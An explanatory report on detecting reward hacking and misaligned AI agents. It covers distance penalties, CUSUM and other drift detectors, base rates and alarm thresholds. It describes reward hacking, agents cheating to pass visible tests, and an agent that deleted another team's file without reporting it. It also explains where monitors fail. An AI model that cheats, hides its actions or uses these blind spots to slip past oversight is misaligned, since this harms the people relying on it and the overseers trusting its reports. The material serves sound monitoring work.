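Both kinds of penalty prevented the disasters in the "no penalty" column. With the penalty on choices, the pandemic and insulin policies were only about as good as the reference, while the penalty on occupancy improved on the reference in every case. The occupancy penalty achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward with insulin, but only 21% in the pandemic, where staying near the reference may have ruled out most of what a better policy would do.

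Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt, where the two kinds of distance are the same. Training with either a χ² or a KL divergence penalty improved on the reference, but one of the five chatbots trained with the best KL penalty still hacked its reward. An AI judge preferred that chatbot's answers to the reference's only 12% of the time, compared with about 52–54% for all five chatbots trained with the χ² penalty.

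These results depend on the penalty's weight, and the table uses the weights that gave the best true reward. In traffic, one weight on the KL divergence between occupancy measures gave a true reward of −1.25 thousand, but half that weight gave −53.39 thousand. Too much weight can also do harm. With insulin, five times the best χ² weight gave −113.3 thousand, much worse than the reference. An operator who cannot measure the true reward would have trouble finding a good weight by trial and error.

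### Preparing for the worst true reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, tried to reduce the dependence on one particular proxy. They considered every possible true reward that has a given correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy. They then trained a policy to do as well as possible under whichever of these rewards was worst for it. This leads to a new guarantee:

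gain in true reward ≥ r × gain in proxy reward − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (gain in proxy reward)²)

The units are the same as in Laidlaw and colleagues' formula. In the earlier example, with r = 0.8, χ² = 0.25 and a proxy gain of 0.4, that formula guaranteed a true gain of at least 0.125, and the new one guarantees at least 0.14.

The difference comes from subtracting the square of the proxy gain from χ². A policy needs a χ² divergence of at least 0.16 to gain 0.4 on the proxy, so the new formula penalizes only the divergence beyond that minimum. If the policy had a divergence of exactly 0.16, the guaranteed gain would be 0.32.

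In the experiments, the new method did far better in the worst case. In the traffic task, under the worst-case true reward, Laidlaw and colleagues' method scored about 19,600 standard deviations below the reference, compared with 268 for the new method. These figures assume an adversary who picks the reward after seeing the policy. Under the actual true reward, Laidlaw and colleagues' method did better in the traffic, tomato and chatbot tasks, while the new method did better in the insulin and pandemic tasks. The new method protects against the worst case but earns a somewhat lower reward in some of the cases where the proxy is not as bad as feared.

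In the pandemic simulation, Liu and colleagues found that Laidlaw and colleagues' method scored −12.84, worse than the reference policy's −12.01, although the original experiments had found an improvement. They also trained a version of their own method that treats the true reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as infections and the severity of the rules. The weights in the worst case show where a policy is vulnerable. When they added political cost to the features, it had one of the two largest weights for the policy trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. Someone could have used this to spot the problem with acting early, but only if they had thought to include political cost as a feature.

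Liu and colleagues also found that the original experiments had undertrained the classifier that estimates the distance between occupancy measures, so policies still visited situations that the reference never reached. In the traffic environment, more training cut the time spent in such situations from 0.038% to 0.018%, but it lowered the true reward there and in the tomato environment. In the insulin and pandemic environments, the classifier found no such situations for any policy, though Liu and colleagues suspect it may have missed rare ones.

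The new method needs a value for r, and a poor choice can greatly reduce the true reward. In the tomato world, r = 0.4 gave a true reward of 8.24, compared with 5.96 for the reference. Setting r to 0.1 or 0.7 gave less than 0.2.

### When no penalty weight works

Finding the right weight assumes that one exists. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested this assumption in four grid worlds. In each, they trained a safe reference policy, a hacking policy that maximizes the proxy reward, and an intended policy that maximizes the true reward. They then asked whether any weight on the distance from the reference would rank the intended policy above the other two:

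score = proxy reward − weight × distance from the reference

The reference has a distance of zero. To beat it, the intended policy's extra proxy reward must exceed its penalty, which sets an upper limit on the weight:

weight < (intended policy's proxy reward − reference's proxy reward) / intended policy's distance

The hacking policy usually earns more proxy reward than the intended one. If it is also farther from the reference, the weight must be large enough to cancel its advantage:

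weight > (hacking policy's proxy reward − intended policy's proxy reward) / (hacking policy's distance − intended policy's distance)

The paper reverses the second sign in one place, but the version here follows from the paper's own inequality. A suitable weight exists only if the lower limit is below the upper one, that is, only if the intended policy earns more extra proxy reward per unit of distance than the hacking policy.

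Suppose the records office's reference policy clears 40 error flags, the intended policy clears 60 at a distance of 0.5, and a policy that deletes flagged records clears 100. If the deleting policy has a distance of 2, any penalty weight between about 27 and 40 makes the intended policy score highest. If its distance is only 1, no weight does, because the weight would have to be above 80 for the intended policy to beat the deleting policy and below 40 for it to beat the reference. If the deleting policy is closer to the reference than the intended policy is, a penalty only increases the deleting policy's lead over the intended one.

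Opryshko and colleagues repeated the test for 10 training runs in each grid world. They needed policies with some randomness to calculate distances, so they either made better-rated actions more likely or had the policy act randomly 5% of the time and otherwise take its best action. The table shows the share of runs in which a suitable weight existed.

| Randomness and distance | Box moving | Absent supervisor | Tomatoes | Rocks and diamonds |
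|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better actions more likely, √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Better actions more likely, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% random actions, √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random actions, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In the rocks and diamonds world, the robot should collect diamonds, which earn 1 point each. A switch makes each rock appear to earn 10 points, when it should lose the robot 1 point. No weight worked in any run, probably because the hack earns so many points. In the absent-supervisor world, the hack is a forbidden shortcut that goes unpunished when nobody is watching, and some weight worked in 40–100% of runs.

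The test makes it easier for a penalty to pass by allowing a different weight for each run, chosen with full knowledge of the three policies. But it considers only the best intended policy, so a penalty that fails could still lead training to another policy that is safe and better than the reference.

This may help explain why Laidlaw and colleagues' occupancy penalty did so well on the tomato task when most runs of this test failed. The two references were also very different. Laidlaw and colleagues' reference came from training on the true reward, so it was probably already close to the intended policy. Opryshko and colleagues' reference had learned in a version of the world without the object that makes dry tomatoes look watered. If the best way to keep the archive is very unlike what the records office's clerks do now, the clerks are a less convenient reference than Laidlaw and colleagues'.

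Opryshko and colleagues propose filtering an agent's experiences instead of penalizing distance. Before the agent learns from a surprising new experience, their method forecasts the policies the agent would learn with and without it. The method then scores both policies using the agent's current estimate of reward and discards the experience if learning from it leads to a lower score. In four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, the method performed about as well as training on the true reward.

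The method still needs trustworthy data. Without initial training on examples free of hacking, it did no better than ordinary training. In the tomato world, it also needed a model of the environment that was unaffected by the visual trick.

### What penalties imply for alarms

An alarm works only if bad policies are farther from the reference than good ones. For a penalty to work, the good policies must also get enough proxy reward to offset their distance. In the records example, the intended policy had a distance of 0.5 and the deleting policy a distance of 1, so an alarm set at 0.75 would separate them even though no penalty weight would work. The failures in Opryshko and colleagues' test therefore don't show that an alarm would have failed too.

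The success of a distance penalty does not show that an alarm based on the same distance would work. The penalty can prevent reward hacking by keeping a policy away from all unfamiliar behavior, including improvements. An alarm would flag those improvements, and somebody would have to review them.

Still, Laidlaw and colleagues' results suggest that comparing occupancy measures could improve Pan and colleagues' detectors, which compared only action choices. Occupancy measures would distinguish a driver who stops briefly on a ramp, which is not unusual, from one who stays there indefinitely. None of these four papers tested such a detector. It would also depend on a classifier like the one Liu and colleagues found inadequate, and a classifier that misses rare situations would make a dangerous policy look close to the reference.

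Using the same distance as both a training penalty and an alarm also makes the alarm less useful. Pan and colleagues warned that a detector used in training has to withstand a policy learning to get around it. If the penalty works as designed, the trained policy will have a small distance whether or not it still hacks its reward, so an alarm based on that distance is unlikely to catch the hacking. An office that trains its agent this way should base its alarm on something the penalty did not measure, such as how many old complaints are still in the archive.

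## Control charts, CUSUM and drift detectors

Pan and colleagues' detectors scored each trained policy once. An office with a working agent has a log that grows every day, and the office must keep deciding whether the latest entries justify an alarm. A more sensitive alarm catches changes sooner but goes off by chance more often. Quality engineers have worked on this trade-off since the 1920s, and most drift detectors in machine learning are variations on their control charts.

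The examples below use the records agent that deletes as often as the clerks do until it saves a misleading note, and more often after that. A chart can show that its deletions have risen and roughly when the rise began, but not why.

### The Shewhart chart

A Shewhart chart starts with a reference period that the office presumes to be normal. Suppose that during an approved month the agent takes 2,000 actions a day, and 5% of them are deletions. The chart's center line is then 100 deletions a day. If the actions are independent, the daily count has a standard deviation (sigma) of √(2,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 9.7. The control limits are three sigma above and below the center line, at about 129 and 71, and a daily count outside them triggers an alarm.

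With independent, normally distributed data, a point falls outside these limits by chance 0.27% of the time. The average run length, the mean number of observations before an alarm, is therefore 1/0.0027, or about 370. A chart with one point per day would produce about one false alarm a year.

If the saved note makes the agent delete 300 records a day, the chart catches it on the first day. A rise to 110 a day is much harder to catch because it is a shift of only one sigma. The upper limit is still two sigma away, so each day's count has a 2.3% chance of exceeding it. The chart takes 44 days on average to catch the change, and by then the agent has made about 440 extra deletions.

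These figures also assume that the office knows the true center line and sigma. The online textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* simulated a standard way of estimating sigma from a reference period, and about one estimate in ten was more than 10% too low. An estimate 10% too low puts the limits at 2.7 times the true sigma, which cuts the mean time between false alarms from 370 observations to 144. The chapter recommends widening the limits enough that this mean time reaches its target with 90% probability, which slows detection only slightly.

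### Adding up small deviations

A Shewhart chart judges each point separately, so it ignores the fact that the last ten days were all a little high. In 1954, E. S. Page introduced the CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which uses that information:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the latest observation's distance above the center line, in units of sigma. At each step, the chart adds x_t to the sum and subtracts an allowance k, so ordinary variation tends to bring the sum back down. If the sum would fall below zero, the chart resets it to zero. It raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold h. A second sum tracks decreases in the same way.

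The allowance k determines the size of shift the chart detects best. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the shift the operator wants to catch, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one sigma. A smaller k makes the chart slower to react to large shifts. Raising the threshold h reduces false alarms but delays real ones. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, illustrate this with simulated data that shift by a tenth of a sigma after 500 observations. A threshold of 2 caught the shift 60 observations later, while a threshold of 1 gave a false alarm at observation 112.

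The textbook chapter works through 15 simulated values with a sigma of 5. The mean is 50 for the first seven values and about 56.5 afterward. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the sum develops like this around the change:

| Observation | Value | x_t | S_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
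| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

The CUSUM raises its alarm at observation 12, the fifth after the change. None of the 15 values lies outside the Shewhart limits of 35 and 65, so the Shewhart chart never raises an alarm.

The point where the sum last rose above zero is an estimate of when the change began, so the office can start reading the log there. The estimate can be poor. In this example, the sum had been above zero since observation 2, six observations before the real change.

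The chapter also gives average run lengths for both charts, with limits on both sides:

| Shift in the mean | Shewhart | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 sigma | 155 | 38 |
| 1 sigma | 44 | 10 |
| 2 sigma | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 sigma | 2.0 | 2.6 |

For the agent that now deletes 110 records a day, the CUSUM cuts the average detection time from 44 days to about 10 and gives fewer false alarms. Many operators run a Shewhart chart alongside the CUSUM. *Using ARL (Average Run Length)*, from the statistical software maker JMP, finds that the Shewhart chart detects shifts above about 2.5 sigma faster than the CUSUM does.

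After an alarm, the office might correct the agent's note and put the agent back to work without being sure the correction succeeded. Starting the sum at h/2 instead of zero makes the chart more sensitive just after the restart. If the one-sigma shift is still there, the average delay in detecting it falls from 10.4 observations to 6.4, while the mean time to a false alarm falls only from 465 to 430.

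### Scoring each action

Daily counts discard information that the office could use to react during the day. It can instead score each action by its log-likelihood ratio. Suppose it is worried about one particular change, from the clerks' split of 70% reading, 25% editing and 5% deleting to 60%, 25% and 15%. A read then scores ln(0.60/0.70) = −0.154, an edit scores 0 and a deletion scores ln(0.15/0.05) = +1.099.

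If the office knew that the change had begun at a certain action, it could measure the evidence by adding up the scores from that action onward. It doesn't know, so it considers every possible starting point and keeps the one with the largest sum. It does not have to redo this search for each new action. The best starting point so far remains the best unless its sum has become negative, in which case the office does better to drop the old evidence and start again from zero. This gives

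S_n = max(0, S_{n−1} + score of action n)

A deletion, a read, an edit and another deletion would take the sum from zero to 1.10, 0.94, 0.94 and 2.04.

This is the same chart as before. For normal data whose mean rises by δ standard deviations, the log-likelihood ratio of an observation x is δ × (x − δ/2). Dividing by δ leaves x − k, where k is half the shift.

The agent's average score is −0.053 while it behaves like the clerks and +0.072 after the change. Apart from the minus sign, these are the two KL divergences between the agent and the clerks, so after the change each action raises the sum by an average equal to the agent's divergence from human behavior. Resetting the sum at zero is essential because otherwise 10,000 normal actions would take it to about −530, and the agent would then need about 7,300 actions of the new kind to bring it back to zero.

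The office might set h at ln 10,000, or 9.21. According to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025), a threshold of ln γ makes the mean time to a false alarm at least γ observations, or 10,000 actions here. This is because a likelihood ratio has an expected value of 1 at every step if nothing has changed. Each time the sum starts from zero, its chance of reaching ln γ before the next reset is therefore at most 1/γ. A false alarm takes at least γ of these runs from zero on average, and each run lasts at least one action.

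The delay after a real change is roughly h divided by the average score, which is 9.21/0.072, or about 127 actions. By then the agent will have deleted about 19 records, compared with the 6 expected from a clerk.

At 2,000 actions a day, a mean of 10,000 actions between false alarms is five days. This guarantee is conservative because the sum can leave zero only on a deletion, and deletions make up 5% of normal actions. Accounting for this raises the guaranteed mean to about 67,000 actions, or a month. Longer intervals add little detection delay, because the threshold h grows only with the logarithm of γ. For a guaranteed mean of a year (730,000 actions), h would be 13.5 and the delay about 187 actions.

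All this assumes that actions are independent. Nine deletions in a row raise the sum from zero to above 9.21. An agent that first looks for duplicates and then deletes them in a batch would set off the alarm every time, even if it deleted exactly what the clerks would.

### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

Could a better-designed alarm find the extra deletions in fewer than 127 actions? Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, compared all alarm rules whose mean time to a false alarm is at least γ. The comparison used each rule's worst-case delay, the longest average delay over all possible times of change and all possible data before the change. For CUSUM, the worst case is a change that comes when the sum is at zero. As γ grows, no rule can have a worst-case delay appreciably below ln γ / KL, where KL is the divergence of the new behavior from the old.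 CUSUM with a threshold of ln γ achieves that limit.

Lorden's result is approximate for any particular γ. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this criterion for every γ, provided its threshold makes the mean time to a false alarm equal to γ.

Both proofs assume that observations are independent, that a single change happens suddenly and lasts, and that the operator knows the distributions before and after the change. A saved note could well cause a sudden, lasting change, but an agent that gradually becomes more willing to delete would not fit the assumptions. The office will also rarely know in advance what the new behavior will look like.

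A different criterion can also favor a different chart. Xie and colleagues call Lorden's criterion pessimistic because it assumes the least favorable data before the change. They also report that, among rules with the same limit on false alarms, a Shewhart chart that scores observations by likelihood ratio has the highest chance of detecting a change at the moment it occurs. An office that could not recover from a single day of wrongful deletions would care more about that chance than about average delay.

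In 1998, Tze Leung Lai extended Lorden's result to observations that depend on one another. The score then uses the probability of each action given everything that came before it. If the model of the clerks accounts for batches, it assigns a high probability to a tenth deletion after nine in a row, so the tenth adds little to the sum. Lai proved that CUSUM is still approximately optimal if, among other conditions, the average evidence per observation after a change settles at a positive value. As Tartakovsky and colleagues explain, the simple recursion generally doesn't work for such data, so Lai searched only a window of recent starting points. The method is difficult for the office to use because it requires a model of what a clerk would do next at every point in the log, and such a model has all the problems of learned imitations.

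### Preparing for the wrong change

Suppose the agent starts rewriting records that it should only read, so that its actions become 60% reads, 35% edits and 5% deletions. The chart gives every edit a score of zero, and the average score is still negative, at −0.038, so an alarm will come only when deletions happen to cluster. On average that takes at least 11,000 actions, compared with about 360 for a chart designed to detect this change.

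In *Many Steps into One*, Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) worked out how much this kind of mismatch worsens detection in agents that store answers for reuse and keep a tally of whether each one still works. Suppose the tally adds points for a failure, subtracts points for a success and never goes below zero, and the agent discards the answer when the tally reaches a threshold. Zhou and colleagues prove that any such tally, whatever points it uses, is exactly a CUSUM for one particular change in the failure rate, even if its designers never chose one. If a good answer fails 5% of the time, a tally that adds and subtracts equal points is the best detector of a rise to 95%.

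An outdated answer may fail much less often than that. If its failure rate rises from 5% to 25%, the tally changes by an average of −0.5 points per use, so it moves away from the threshold. The paper shows how the delay depends on the average score after the change, where γ is again the mean time to a false alarm:

| Average score after the change | Delay grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Positive | ln γ |
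| Zero | (ln γ)² |
| Negative | A power of γ |

In this example the power is 0.373. The best tally for detecting a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 25% counts one failure as heavily as about seven successes. When false alarms are about 160,000 uses apart on average, this tally detects the change in 41 uses, 5.7 times as fast as the tally with equal points. When they are 3 million uses apart on average, it takes 54 uses and is 13 times as fast.

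Tallies that can go below zero are worse still, because a long good record builds up credit that failures must use up first. Under one such rule, modeled on a published agent-memory system, an answer whose failure rate rises from 5% to 25% has at least an 89% chance of never being discarded. (The theory assumes independent outcomes that someone has verified, but tallies of this kind also left many outdated answers in use when Zhou and colleagues tried them with language models.)

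A chart reacts quickly only if the new behavior is closer, in KL divergence, to the behavior it was built to detect than to normal behavior. For the office's chart, the cutoff is a deletion rate of about 9.2%, if deletions replace reads. Below that rate, the average score is negative. A rise from 5% to 8%, for example, is closer to the clerks' behavior than to the 15% rate the chart was built to detect, so the delay increases steeply as the office raises the threshold to avoid false alarms.

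It is therefore safer to design a chart for the smallest change that matters. A chart designed for a rise to 8% detects that rise in roughly 1,100 actions. It detects a rise to 15% in roughly 210 actions, compared with 127 for a chart designed for 15%. Zhou and colleagues likewise recommend using the lower end of the range when the size of a change is uncertain.

An office that wants to watch for several unrelated changes can run a chart for each. If it runs ten, raising every threshold by ln 10, or 2.3, keeps the overall guarantee of 10,000 actions and delays the alarm about deletions by only about 32 actions. But the office still has to think of the ten changes in advance, and the charts will miss any action that none of them includes, as happened with the edits.

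### Other drift detectors

The other common detectors differ in what they watch and in how much they promise about false alarms.

| Method | What it watches | What it assumes | What it guarantees about false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWMA | An average that favors recent data | Independent data with a known mean and sigma | A chosen mean time between them |
| Page-Hinkley | The same sum as CUSUM | Usually, that the average so far is a good reference | The same as CUSUM, but only with a known, fixed reference |
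| DDM | The share of outputs that are wrong | Someone checks every output, and errors are independent | Nothing precise |
| ADWIN | The average over a window of variable length | Independent values within a known range | A maximum probability at each step |
| Two-sample test | A reference batch and a recent batch | Independent observations | A maximum probability for each test |
| Betting-based detector | Winnings from bets that behavior has changed | A correct limit on the odds of each event, given the past | A minimum mean time, and few early ones |

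**EWMA** stands for exponentially weighted moving average. The chart updates an average z with each observation x:

z_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)z_{t−1}

With λ = 0.2, the latest observation has a weight of 20%, and the two before it have weights of 16% and 12.8%. The chart raises an alarm when the weighted average goes outside its limits. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, an EWMA chart with λ = 0.2 can match the CUSUM in the earlier table almost exactly, averaging 465 observations between false alarms and taking 10.4 to detect a one-sigma shift. Setting λ at 0.4 makes the chart slightly slower for small shifts and faster for large ones. An EWMA is also easier to read than a CUSUM because its value estimates the current level, such as "about 112 deletions a day", which an office manager can understand without knowing about thresholds.

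Charts of the average can miss an agent that becomes erratic, because an agent that deletes 50 records one day and 150 the next still averages 100. A Shewhart chart would catch a swing this large at once, but a smaller increase in spread could go unnoticed for months. The textbook chapter recommends a second CUSUM on the size of the deviations, regardless of direction. It detects a 50% increase in the standard deviation after an average of 19 observations, compared with 103 for a Shewhart chart of the same quantity with the same rate of false alarms.

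**Page-Hinkley** is machine-learning researchers' name for what quality engineers call CUSUM. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* that the two are mathematically equivalent. In practice, the two fields set up the chart differently. Quality engineers take the normal mean from a target or a reference period and choose the threshold to get a particular false-alarm rate. Machine-learning researchers most often use the average of all the data so far, including the newest observation, and say little about how much the data normally vary. Without knowing that variation, nobody can tell how often a given threshold will cause false alarms. The running average also absorbs part of any change. For example, after 30 days at 100 deletions a day and 30 days at 110, the average is 105.

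The **Drift Detection Method (DDM)** tracks the error rate of a model whose outputs someone checks. After n checked outputs with an error rate p, it calculates the standard error s = √(p(1 − p)/n) and stores the values of p and s from the point where p + s was lowest. It gives a warning when the current p + s exceeds the stored p by twice the stored s, and declares drift at three times. These thresholds resemble Shewhart limits, but DDM tests the average error rate since its last reset, so a long record of few errors delays detection. If the error rate jumps from 5% to 15%, DDM takes about 160 more outputs to declare drift when the jump comes after 1,000 outputs, and about 450 when it comes after 10,000.

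**ADWIN**, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent values, such as a 1 for every deletion and a 0 for every other action. It splits the window into an older and a newer part at many different points and compares their averages. When the averages differ by more than

√(ln(4n/δ) / 2m), where 1/m = 1/(length of older part) + 1/(length of newer part)

it reports a change and drops the older part. Here n is the length of the whole window and δ is the false-alarm probability that the operator accepts at each step. ADWIN needs no reference period and no guess about the size or direction of the change. This generality makes it slower. With 10,000 normal actions in the window and δ = 0.002, it would need about 920 further actions to notice a rise in deletions from 5% to 15%, compared with 127 for the CUSUM built for that change. The formula holds for any values between 0 and 1, so it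 takes no advantage of the fact that deletions are normally rare, and practical versions use a tighter limit.

**Two-sample tests** compare a batch of reference data with a batch of recent data. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of ways to monitor medical AI, describes the general form, in which an alarm is raised when some measure of distance between the two batches exceeds a limit. The measure could be any of the distances between an agent and people, or a standard statistical test. If the clerks' 100 actions split 70-25-5 and the agent's split 60-25-15, a chi-squared test gives a p-value of 5.6%, just above the usual 5% cutoff for significance. With 200 actions each and the same percentages, the p-value is 0.3%.

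A 5% significance threshold limits the false alarm rate for a single test. An office that runs a new test every day will get a false alarm about once every 20 days, so it needs a stricter threshold or a method designed for repeated testing.

### Betting on a change

**Betting-based detectors** are designed for data that is checked repeatedly. In a simple version, a new imaginary gambler arrives with $1 at every action and bets on deletions from then on. Each gambler's money is multiplied by 2.9 whenever the agent deletes a record and by 0.9 whenever it does something else. If the chance of a deletion is at most 5%, no gambler can expect to profit, because 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 2.9 = 1. After n actions, the n gamblers should therefore have a combined total of at most $n on average.

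The office raises an alarm when the gamblers' combined wealth reaches $10,000. Their expected wealth can never exceed the expected number of actions, so a false alarm takes at least 10,000 actions on average. If deletions rise to 15%, each gambler's wealth grows at an average rate of about 7% per action, so the alarm comes after roughly 130 actions, almost as fast as with the likelihood-ratio CUSUM.

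*Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) studies this kind of detector, known as an e-detector. It also limits early false alarms, which a guarantee about the mean time to a false alarm does not. A rule that had a 50% chance of raising an alarm at the first action, and otherwise waited until action 20,000, would have a mean of about 10,000 but would be useless. With an e-detector, the probability of a false alarm within t actions is at most t/10,000, so it is at most 1% within the first 100. Ramdas proves that a more general form of this limit, which also covers offices that decide when to stop monitoring as they go along, holds only for rules that can be written as e-detectors. An average of e-detectors is itself an e-detector, so the office could average its ten charts and keep the same limit on false alarms.

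These guarantees don't require actions to be independent, as long as the bets are fair, meaning that the chance of a deletion is at most 5% at every action, whatever has just happened. Clerks who delete duplicates in batches break that condition even if only 5% of their actions are deletions, because one deletion makes the next much more likely. The office could give the gamblers worse odds in the middle of a batch, but setting those odds properly would again require a model of what clerks do next.

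### Which detectors need correct answers

DDM needs each output to be labeled right or wrong. The other methods can track either errors or behavior, such as the number of deletions. Some CUSUM charts also need known outcomes because of what they track. The chart Franck and colleagues propose checks whether events to which a model assigns an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time, so it requires a record of which events happened. The tallies Zhou and colleagues analyze require verified successes and failures.

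Watching errors has two large advantages. First, an agent that finds duplicates the clerks overlooked will delete more without making more mistakes, so it won't set off an alarm. Second, error rates can show that unchanged behavior has become wrong. Guan and colleagues give the example of new clinical guidelines that change the right answer for the same patient. Similarly, if a new law required the office to keep old complaints for ten years, an agent that kept deleting them as before would look steady on a chart of its actions, even though those deletions were now errors.

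But correct answers are rarely available for a deployed agent's decisions. Nobody tells the office which of yesterday's 100 deletions were mistakes. Xie suggests monitoring signals such as human corrections, and the office could count how often staff ask for a deleted record back. Like other outcomes, those requests may come too late, perhaps years too late.

The office could instead check a few deletions at random. Suppose it checks five a day and builds a likelihood-ratio CUSUM for a rise in wrongful deletions from 5% to 25%. If it accepts one false alarm a year, or one in 1,825 checks, the chart needs about 33 checks, or about a week, to detect the rise. The agent will have wrongly deleted about 170 records by then, so the office should keep backups for more than a week.

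## False alarms and base rates

An office that monitors one agent on a Shewhart chart with three-sigma limits and one point a day gets about one false alarm a year. A company with 10,000 agents, each on its own chart, gets about 27 a day (0.27% of 10,000). Suppose one of those agents is misaligned and its chart has an 80% chance of raising an alarm each day. The company then gets an average of 0.8 correct alarms and 27 false ones a day. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 0.8/27.8, or 2.9%.

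It is this low because of the base rate, the share of monitored agents or runs that are in fact misaligned. Here the base rate is 1 in 10,000. In general,

precision = (base rate × catch rate) / (base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

The same charts look much better in a fleet with more misaligned agents:

| Misaligned agents out of 10,000 | Correct alarms per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
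|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 27 | 3% |
| 10 | 8 | 27 | 23% |
| 100 | 80 | 27 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 24 | 97% |

The company could act only when an agent sets off its chart two days in a row. If the days are independent, this leaves about one false alarm every two weeks, while the misaligned agent still has a 64% chance of setting off the chart on both days. Precision rises to about 90%. But an aligned agent working through an archive full of duplicates will delete an unusual number of records today and probably tomorrow, so the second alarm may add little evidence of misalignment.

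### How common is misalignment?

Nobody knows the base rate for agents at work, and it seems to differ enormously between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security startup Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

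The earlier hypothetical alarm goes off in 60% of misaligned runs and 5% of aligned ones. If cheating counts as misalignment, 9% of its alerts are correct when the base rate is 0.8%, and 95% are correct when it is 62.8%. An office that switched to a different model without changing its monitor could therefore be right to ignore most alerts before the switch and to believe nearly all of them afterward.

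The rate for a single model is also uncertain. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which would put the precision of the same alarm between 13% and 50%.

These rates come from test scenarios that give agents an opportunity to cheat, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often an agent in a records office would misbehave. Figures from real use are far lower. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations, fewer than one in 10,000, set off alerts of moderate severity, and many of those came from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest severity. The monitor may have missed cases, so this is not quite a base rate, but it suggests that a company should expect a rate closer to the first row of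 the table than the last.

The agents' instructions also matter. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work.

A company can estimate its own base rate by auditing randomly chosen runs, including ones that set off no alarm. If 300 such runs contain no misconduct, the base rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without misconduct, so the company will have to guess the rate when misconduct is rare.

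### Choosing a threshold by cost

Even at 2.9% precision, following up every alarm can be worthwhile. The company carries out about 34 needless investigations for each one that finds a misaligned agent, so the policy is worthwhile if missing a misaligned agent costs more than 34 times as much as a needless investigation.

It can do better by choosing the threshold to suit the costs. Evidence of a given strength is worth investigating when

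probability of misalignment × cost of a missed case > probability of no misalignment × cost of a needless investigation

Since evidence multiplies the odds of misalignment by its likelihood ratio, this is the same as requiring

likelihood ratio > (cost of a needless investigation / cost of a missed case) × (1 − base rate) / base rate

If a needless investigation costs $200, a missed case costs $100,000 and the base rate is 1 in 10,000, the likelihood ratio has to exceed about 20 to justify investigating. At a base rate of 1 in 100, it only has to exceed about 0.2. The company should then investigate even agents whose behavior is mildly reassuring, because they are still likely enough to be misaligned to justify spending $200.

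The rule also gives limits for a chart. Suppose the misaligned agent's daily deletions average 3.84 sigma above the center line, which is what produces an 80% chance of exceeding a three-sigma limit. (For the records agent, that would be 137 deletions a day instead of 100.) If the office watches only for increases, the best limits, in sigma, are as follows:

| Base rate | A missed case costs 10 times as much | 100 times as much | 1,000 times as much |
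|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

A tenfold change in either the base rate or the cost ratio moves the limit by only 0.6 sigma, but lowering the limit from 3.1 to 2.5 sigma produces six or seven times as many false alarms.

How much a false alarm disrupts work depends on what the office does in response. Pausing an agent for ten minutes while someone reads its log disrupts almost nothing, so a weak signal can justify it. Replacing the agent and redoing a month of its work needs much stronger evidence. One chart can have a separate limit for each response.

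### Catching cheats at chess

Chess has the most developed system for detecting misconduct by comparing play with a human reference. A cheat secretly takes moves from an engine, a program that plays better than any person. FIDE, the international chess federation, recognizes a two-stage test for such cheating, which quickly screens all players and then fully tests a few. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, designed formulas and software for both stages.

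The full test uses a model that predicts how likely a player of a given rating is to choose each legal move. *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation* (Regan, 2024) explains that strong engines first assign a value to every move, and the model uses no other information about chess. It has three settings for the player's skill: sensitivity to small differences in value, consistency in avoiding tactical blunders, and a third that reflects how shallowly the player thinks. Regan fitted these settings to in-person games from 2010–2019 between players of almost equal rating, at levels from near-beginner to world champion.

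The model makes each move's probability a power of the best move's probability:

probability of a move = (probability of the best move)^exponent

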